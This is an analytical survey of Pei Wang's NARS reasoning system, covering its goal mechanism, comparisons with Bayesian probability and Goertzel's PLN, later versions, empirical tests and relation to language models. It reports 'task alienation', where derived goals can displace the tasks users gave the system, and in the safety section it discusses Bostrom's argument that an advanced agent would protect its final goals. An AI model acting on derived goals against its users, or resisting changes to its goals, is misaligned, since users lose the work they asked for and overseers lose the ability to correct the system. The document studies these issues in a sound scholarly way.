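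Goals can also persist after they stop being useful, with more serious effects. NARS may adopt goal P because it believes that P leads to goal Q, then learn that P makes Q harder to achieve, yet P does not automatically go away. Wang calls this "task alienation", and says that derived goals can become strong enough to prevent the system from carrying out the tasks its users gave it. He regards this as unavoidable when knowledge and resources are short, and as a source of both originality and trouble. NARS has some protection because all the goals it is considering can raise or lower the desirability of an operation before the system carries it out, but this helps only if the users' goals still have enough weight.

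### Problems without algorithms

In theoretical computer science, a problem is a whole class of cases, such as sorting any list of numbers. A solution is an algorithm, a fixed procedure that produces the right output for every case and then stops. Computability theory deals with whether such a procedure exists, and complexity theory with how quickly the time and memory it needs grow as the cases get larger.

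Wang thinks this framework puts AI researchers in an odd position. They fail if they find no efficient algorithm, but if they do find one, people complain that the computer is only following instructions. Hofstadter called this Tesler's Theorem, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Wang agrees with the complaint, because the programmer used intelligence to solve the problem and the computer merely applies the solution.

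Wang (2009), in *Case-by-Case Problem Solving*, describes the alternative of treating each occurrence of a problem as a new case. People rarely need a method for sorting every possible list, because they have one particular list to sort and use what they know in the time they have. NARS works in a similar way. It has no special state for waiting for a problem or for having finished one, and it may handle the same list differently from one day to the next.

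NARS is a program on an ordinary computer, so the obvious objection is that everything it does follows an algorithm. Wang replies in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving* that whether NARS is computing depends on the scale of description. A single cycle is a computation that turns one state of memory into the next. The system's whole life is also a computation, with all its experience as input and all its behaviour as output. But answering a single question is not a computation in the textbook sense, because the question alone does not determine the answer. A sorting program, by contrast, is computing on all three scales.

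A critic could object that if the input includes the contents of memory and everything that arrives while NARS is working, the answer is again a function of the input. Wang accepts this description, but says that such an "algorithm" could only be written down afterwards and would never be used again, so calling it one wouldn't help to analyse the system. This seems right, but it makes his claim more modest. Even an ordinary database gives different answers to the same query as its contents change. NARS differs in how much of its history one would have to specify, and it is still subject to every theorem about what computers cannot do.

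One of those theorems, proved by Turing, is that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually halt. Wang mentions a procedure that gets around this in a limited sense. It reports "no" at once, then runs the program and changes its report to "yes" if the program halts. Its last report is always correct, but a user who sees "no" can never be sure it is the last report. Giving up final answers lets a machine attempt more problems, but the user loses the assurance an algorithm would provide.

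Wang makes a similar trade-off with complexity. Many AI programs work on small examples but stall on large ones because they search every possibility. NARS never searches exhaustively, even when its memory is small, so a hard problem cannot stall it. It lowers the problem's priority and turns to something else. Wang says that computational complexity therefore "disappears" at the level of problem solving. This is an overstatement, because although each step takes constant time, the number of steps needed for a good answer may still grow enormously, and then the user gets a poor answer or none.

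When no reliable algorithm can solve a problem within the available time and memory, Wang gives up predictability and repeatability in exchange for flexibility. This is a good argument against the view that a computer can never do more than its programmer worked out in advance, but only tests of NARS could show that it solves hard problems well.

### What a probability leaves out

Bayesians represent a reasoner's beliefs as probabilities that together form one consistent distribution. When the reasoner learns a piece of evidence E, the new probability of a statement S is the old probability of S given E. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, objects that a single number does not show how much evidence it is based on, which is also why he added confidence to frequency. The economist John Maynard Keynes had already observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower a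 probability, but either way gives the conclusion a more substantial basis.

The omission matters when two sources disagree. Suppose one trial finds that a drug helps 30 per cent of patients, and another finds that it helps 60 per cent. If the first trial had 10 patients and the second had 1,000, the combined figure is about 60 per cent. If the sizes were reversed, it is about 30 per cent, so nobody can combine the two percentages correctly without knowing the sizes.

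Wang (1993), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, traces the difficulty to the difference between explicit and implicit conditions. The evidence E is an explicit condition of the new probability. The background knowledge used to set up the prior distribution is an implicit condition, because it appears nowhere in the formula. Bayes' theorem can process a new fact only if the fact is an event to which the distribution already gives some probability. Much of the background knowledge is not such an event, so the theorem cannot revise it. Wang (2004), in *The limitation of Bayesianism*, concludes that one probability for each belief is not enough in a system that must revise its beliefs.

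Bayesians have a good reply, which is to treat the drug's success rate as an unknown quantity and assign a probability to each value it might have. This distribution is wide after 10 patients and narrow after 1,000, so its width reflects the amount of evidence. Judea Pearl, in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (1987), went further and argued that the model that yields a probability already contains the information about that probability's accuracy. Henry Kyburg, in *Higher Order Probabilities* (1987), showed that one can always replace probabilities of probabilities with ordinary ones from a larger joint distribution.

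The reply is stronger still because Wang's own formula fits it. Statisticians usually describe an unknown success rate with a beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b). Each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 1 to b. A Bayesian who favours neither outcome can start with both parameters equal to k/2. After w⁺ successes and w⁻ failures, with w = w⁺ + w⁻, the mean is:

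(w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k)

If we write f and c in terms of the evidence, Wang's expectation, c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, reduces to the same expression. Setting k = 2 gives Laplace's rule, which corresponds to a Bayesian who starts by treating every rate as equally likely. The default in NARS, k = 1, corresponds to the Jeffreys prior, which many statisticians use when they know little in advance.

Revision also matches, since both methods add the new counts to the old ones. In Bayesian terms, the mean is a weighted average of the observed frequency and the initial guess of 0.5, and confidence, c, is the weight on the frequency. The parameter k, which Wang calls a system's personality, is the strength of its prior.

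Wang acknowledges the resemblance, and notes that the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability yields exactly his interval for the near future. But he insists that the interpretations differ. A distribution over success rates seems to presuppose a true rate, and an open system has no grounds for assuming that its frequencies will ever converge. He adds that if the distribution is itself an estimate, it needs another distribution over it, and so on forever.

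These objections are weaker than they look. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a person can reason this way without believing in a true rate. The person's probabilities only have to stay the same when the observations are reordered, however long the sequence, and NARS also ignores order when it pools evidence by adding. A Bayesian can stop the regress after one level, just as Wang stops after choosing k.

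NARS differs more from probability theory when beliefs interact. The match with the beta distribution applies to one statement and its own evidence, but not to the rules for deduction, induction and abduction. According to *A non-equivalence between Non-Axiomatic Logic and Probability Theory* (2025), a probability describes a belief relative to the alternatives in a shared space, whereas frequency and confidence describe it independently. Frequencies in NARS reflect shared properties as well as instances.

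Evaluating each statement separately takes little computation. A full joint distribution over just 30 yes-or-no statements needs more than a billion numbers, although Bayesian networks need far fewer when most statements depend directly on only a few others. However, beliefs evaluated separately can be incoherent. Wang makes sure that the expectations of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so that nobody can exploit the system by betting on both, but nothing guarantees coherence across all its beliefs. NARS can evaluate "P and Q" using different evidence than it used for P, and may end up expecting the combination more strongly than P alone, which no probability distribution allows.

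Wang's complaint about single numbers thus applies to a crude Bayesianism that few statisticians practise. His point about background knowledge is partly right. A Bayesian can revise anything included in the model beforehand, but Bayes' theorem provides no way to build a new model when something unexpected falls outside the old one. This is a problem for a machine that must accept any sentence its language can express.

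### Fuzzy logic and model-theoretic semantics

Fuzzy logic handles vague words by assigning degrees, so a man of a certain height might be tall to degree 0.7. Wang argues that people struggle to supply such numbers because it is unclear what the numbers measure, and he would interpret each one as a frequency, the proportion of evidence that is positive. Defenders of fuzzy logic can answer that vagueness is not a lack of evidence, since someone can know a man's exact height and still hesitate to call him tall. Wang's measure can partly accommodate this, because a frequency of 0.7 may come with very high confidence.

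Wang replaces model-theoretic semantics with his own experience-grounded semantics. In *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, his summary of a 2007 paper lists model-theoretic semantics among the things that researchers should not always assume in an AI system. He also objects that the system has no access to the mapping between its words and the objects in a model, so meanings defined by that mapping cannot guide what the system does. That is a good reason to define truth-values in NARS by experience. But an outside observer still needs the ordinary notion of truth to say that a system with plenty of consistent evidence is wrong about the world.

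## Reception and later development, 2006 to 2026

*Rigid Flexibility* received few reviews. Springer's page for the book quotes only one, by Jana Koehler in the reviewing journal Zentralblatt MATH in 2007. Koehler described the book as a new theory of cognition, in contrast to research on specific problems such as planning or learning. She found Wang's survey of the assumptions behind other AI research very interesting, and thought it helped readers compare his theory with its rivals. Her praise concerns the book's exposition more than whether Wang's system would work.

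In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) surveyed 84 cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind, and named NARS among the few that explicitly aimed at AGI. They included only designs that someone had implemented and put to at least one practical use. Ben Goertzel, Wang's former employer at Webmind, gave the fullest technical response.

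### Goertzel's rival logic

Goertzel and his colleagues built a reasoning system called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Goertzel (2024) explains in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities* that the original aim was to capture key aspects of NARS in a framework compatible with probability theory. PLN was meant to behave roughly like NARS when evidence was scarce and more like Bayesian statistics when it was plentiful. It has the same three basic rules as NARS (deduction, induction and abduction) and gives each statement a strength and a confidence, much as Wang gives each a frequency and a confidence.

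In *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues agree with Wang that standard Bayesian methods offer no generally workable way to assess how reliable a probability is. His work partly inspired some of their methods for estimating confidence. They still keep probability theory, mainly because of a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox assumed that a single number measures how plausible a statement is, and showed that any such measure is ordinary probability on a different scale if it meets three conditions. The plausibility of a statement must determine that of its negation, the plausibility of "A and B" must depend only on that of B and that of A given B, and equivalent bodies of information must lead to the same plausibilities.

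NARS falls outside the theorem because it uses two numbers and evaluates each statement separately. Cox therefore did not prove Wang wrong, but he did show that Wang saves time by giving up a kind of consistency that most people would want in a reasoner. Goertzel and colleagues partly sympathise. They say that nobody can yet handle every step of inference by strictly probabilistic methods, so PLN uses other shortcuts where convenient. But unlike Wang, they still treat probability theory as the right foundation.

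In practice, PLN needs to know how common things are. It stores a probability for each term, which is the chance that a randomly chosen object in the current context is an instance of that term. Writing s for strength, its standard formula for deducing "A → C" from "A → B" and "B → C" is:

s(AC) = s(AB)s(BC) + (1 − s(AB))(s(C) − s(B)s(BC))/(1 − s(B))

The first part of PLN's deduction formula covers the As that are also Bs. The second part covers the remaining As, which PLN assumes are Cs as often as other things outside B are. NARS has no term probabilities, so its frequency for the same conclusion is the first part alone. For induction and abduction, PLN reverses one of the premises with Bayes' theorem and then applies deduction. The reversal also requires term probabilities.

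### The odd stranger

In an email discussion in September 2008, Goertzel gave Wang an example with two arguments. In the first, Goertzel has written a book on AGI and so has a certain stranger, so the stranger may be Goertzel. In the second, Goertzel is odd and so is another stranger, so that stranger may be Goertzel. The first argument is much better because far fewer people write books on AGI than are odd. PLN therefore gives the first conclusion a much higher strength than the second. NARS gives both conclusions the same truth-value, (1, 0.45), when the premises have truth-values of (1, 0.9).

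Wang replied that NARS had no information yet about how common the two traits were. If it is given the information that about 100 people are AGI authors and a million are odd, it can assign a frequency of 0.01 to the statement that an AGI author is Goertzel, and 0.000001 to the statement that an odd person is Goertzel. Deduction then gives the same frequencies to the conclusions that each stranger is Goertzel, with a confidence that Wang put at a little under 0.81. These conclusions share evidence with the old ones, so NARS does not merge them and instead selects the new ones, which have higher confidence.

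Wang admitted to taking a shortcut here. The ordinary deduction function would give the conclusion about the first stranger a confidence of only 0.008, so NARS would have to reach the higher figure through negation. His main point was that NARS can draw a tentative conclusion before it has information about how common anything is, whereas PLN must first find or assume those probabilities. That is an advantage, but the tentative conclusion is a poor one. A truth-value of (1, 0.45) has an expectation of 0.72, so until NARS had more evidence, it would rate any odd stranger as more likely than not to be Goertzel.

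### Goertzel's 2024 comparison

Goertzel later asked how much the two systems differ when PLN has almost no information about how common its terms are. He argued that the parts of its formulas containing term probabilities then contribute little, and dropped them. He compared the systems by what he calls the power of a conclusion, its strength (or frequency) multiplied by its confidence. He worked through one example each of deduction, induction and abduction, with k = 0.5. The premises were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.9) for deduction and induction, and (0.5, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.6) for abduction. The last column below gives the results for the same premises using the formulas from Wang's book, with the default k = 1.

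| Rule | PLN | NARS, as Goertzel calculates it | NARS, with the book's formulas and k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Induction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Abduction | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

Goertzel concluded that the two systems often give very similar results under these conditions, though they reach them differently. However, the exact match for deduction does not hold with Wang's standard NARS formula. Goertzel used a different one, which may come from an early version of the system. The close match for induction depends on setting k to 0.5.

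Power is also a questionable measure because it is zero both when the system has overwhelming evidence against a statement and when it has no evidence about it. Wang's expectation measure is near 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

Goertzel himself points out two limits. An alternative deduction formula in PLN gives a power of 0.23 instead of 0.30. Also, when PLN knows how common its terms are, its inductions and abductions generally differ greatly from those of NARS, as in the case of the odd stranger.

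### Arguments over the definition and over safety

Wang restated his definition of intelligence in 2019, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published commentaries on it in 2020. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020), Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued for a "big tent" and preferred a definition that he and others had written in 2016. It describes AI as a science and a set of technologies that are inspired by the ways people use their nervous systems and bodies to sense, learn, reason and act, but that typically work quite differently.

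Stone did not object to Wang's definition as one among many, and he admired how closely it fitted the research on NARS. But he objected to Wang's apparent wish for the whole field to adopt it. He argued that research can be worthwhile without following from any definition of AI, and that a narrow definition can become a way to exclude people. Wang had suggested that an agreed definition would help policymakers judge what AI will be able to do. Stone answered that AI is not one thing, and that governments should regulate its uses sector by sector.

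These disagreements come partly from defining different things. Stone's definition describes a field and could not give a builder a design, while Wang's describes a goal for builders and would exclude much of what people call AI. Stone's most damaging criticism is that Wang's definition is inexact, because "adapt to its environment" implies nothing in particular about beliefs or tasks, and a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means. Wang lists a response to the commentaries, published the same year, and he kept the definition in his later work.

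Wang's view that experience shapes a mind had already led him into an argument about safety. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Muehlhauser (2012) urged him to accept that research on making AGI safe should run ahead of research on making it capable. Luke Muehlhauser was then executive director of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AGI safety, and he favoured work on "Friendly AI", which aims to give a machine goals that are good for humanity. Wang replied that an adaptive system keeps deriving new goals from its beliefs, so its designers cannot fully control its goals unless they also control its experience. He thought that safety would have to come mainly from education, as with children, and that nobody could guarantee it. Muehlhauser agreed that a system's intermediate goals would change, but cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that an advanced agent has a reason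 to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. Bostrom's argument assumes that an agent's final goals govern its behaviour, whereas in NARS derived goals can displace the original ones. But if neither design nor education can guarantee safety, there is more reason for caution, yet Wang thought that nobody had enough evidence to ask others to slow down.

### Later versions of the system

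*Rigid Flexibility* describes version 4.3 of NARS. Patrick Hammer, Tony Lofthouse and Wang later developed OpenNARS, an open-source version in Java, which they presented at a conference in 2016. In 2020 Hammer and Lofthouse introduced OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a new implementation in C. According to Brady's *DriftScript* (2026), ONA emphasises real-time speed and the layers of the logic that deal with time and action.

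Wang set out the logic separately in *Non-Axiomatic Logic* (2013), which has nine layers, one more than the 2006 book. The ninth, NAL-9, lets the system monitor its own reasoning. In his list of selected papers, Wang includes work on emotion (2016), self-awareness (2017), perception (2018 and 2022) and causal inference (2024), and describes the second edition of the logic book (2025) as up to date. The core of the logic has changed little. Xu, who works from the second edition, defines frequency and confidence as the 2006 book does. In 2026 a Shanghai publisher brought out another monograph by Wang, in Chinese, whose title means "Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation".

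### Tests of NARS

Wang and his collaborators have applied NARS or its logic to medical diagnosis, to spotting unusual events in city streets and, with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to warning drivers of collisions. A trial in retail shops shows how much support NARS needed. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (Latapie, Kilic and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team that included Wang combined NARS with other software at the technology company Cisco to monitor shop shelves.

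Conventional image-processing programs turned each camera picture into a set of rectangles and worked out their relative positions. NARS then had to classify each rectangle as a shelf, a product or something else, using four human-written rules. One rule was that a rectangle aligned with a shelf may be a shelf too. The scene contained 152 rectangles, of which 107 were products, and describing it took 1,478 lines of Narsese.

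When NARS received all this at once, its overall accuracy was 46.3 per cent over ten tests in four settings. Labelling every rectangle in the scene a product would have scored 70 per cent. The team blamed the volume of conflicting input and some of the system's inferences, which had scrambled the structure of the data. They then wrote an attention mechanism that gave NARS small, overlapping groups of neighbouring rectangles and kept whichever classification had the higher frequency and confidence. Accuracy rose to 94.7 per cent.

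Those figures support Wang's logic more than his control mechanism. In the shop, NARS could not prioritize well enough on its own, and it succeeded after another program narrowed its options.

Xu found a different kind of weakness in 2026, in how the logic handles goals. Researchers working on NARS have often expressed "avoid being hurt" as a goal of "not hurt". Suppose a system has learned that pressing a button is usually followed by no hurt, with a frequency of 0.9, but that pressing it when a light is on leads to hurt, with a frequency of 0.7. A sensible agent would avoid the button when the light is on and have no reason to press it otherwise. But the system treats "not hurt" as something to achieve and infers that pressing the button achieves it. Because 0.9 is greater than 0.7, it may press the button even when the light is on.

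Xu traces the error to a confusion between pursuing the absence of an event and avoiding the event. He introduces "anti-goals" for things to avoid and an operation that represents actively preventing something. To check the new rules, he built a minimal system and ran it in four situations for 160 cycles each. For the first 80 cycles, it pressed the button at random and learned what happened. It then acted on its own conclusions and chose correctly in all four situations, pressing to get food or prevent hurt and refraining when pressing would cause hurt or prevent food from arriving.

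This confirms that the new rules work in the simple cases Xu designed them for, but it does not show how OpenNARS or ONA would behave with thousands of competing goals. Xu also notes that the 2025 edition does not specify the functions for calculating how strongly the system should desire each derived goal, so an important part of the theory was still unfinished almost twenty years after the book.

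### Programs that feed NARS

People could easily mistake the tests in two other projects from 2026 for tests of NARS. In *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) created a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning problems for programs that translate English into Narsese. Of these, 400 need one or two steps, 300 need three to five and 300 need six to nine. The task in each is to decide whether a claim is true, false or uncertain given some premises. The problems came with versions in predicate logic, which a compiler converted into Narsese. ONA then ran each program for 20 cycles before receiving the question.

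Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA gave the expected answer, so ONA's success on the finished benchmark is guaranteed and is not evidence of how well it reasons. The share of problems it got wrong before this filtering would be more informative. The scoring is also generous, because any answer with a frequency of at least 0.5 counts as "true", including a belief with equal evidence for and against. As a first experiment, Gabriel and Wang trained Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, on the benchmark to choose among the three answers directly, without producing Narsese. They call the results encouraging but give no accuracy figures.

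Narsese is hard for people to read and write, so Brady created DriftScript, a language that uses English keywords such as "believe" and "inherit", and a compiler that turns it into Narsese. The compiler passed all 106 of its tests. In 12 sample programs, a reasoning engine based on ONA produced identical output from DriftScript and handwritten Narsese. These results show that the translation is faithful, but they do not measure the quality of the engine's conclusions.

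Brady does include a small demonstration of the engine. The engine twice observed that seeing food and then grabbing was followed by having food. When it next saw food and had the goal of having food, it grabbed. He warns that the success of plans with several steps depends on the number of cycles, the priorities of concepts and the threshold for action.

### NARS and large trained models

In 2006 Wang suspected that AI research was heading in the wrong direction, but he still expected it to produce valuable tools, so success at any single task would not have counted against his view. Large trained models are harder to explain as tools of this kind, because a single model can hold a conversation, write programs and answer questions in many fields.

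Wang could reply that such a model's internal settings normally stay fixed once training ends, so it does not keep learning from experience as NARS is meant to. That distinction is fair under his definition of intelligence. But the models have acquired much of the flexibility he hoped to get from a different design, and no published trial of NARS has shown nearly as much.

In recent work, Gabriel and Wang describe language models as highly capable at generating language but unreliable when a task needs explicit logical structure, reasoning over many steps or a clear account of uncertainty. The criticism of their reasoning over many steps already looks out of date, since they now write long programs and mathematical proofs. Gabriel and Wang have a stronger case on uncertainty, because most everyday beliefs can't be checked with a proof, and NARS at least records how much evidence it has for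 each belief.

Gabriel and Wang want to combine the two approaches, with a language model translating English into Narsese and NARS doing the reasoning. The project will test whether tools developed under different assumptions can fit together, which Wang doubted in 2006.
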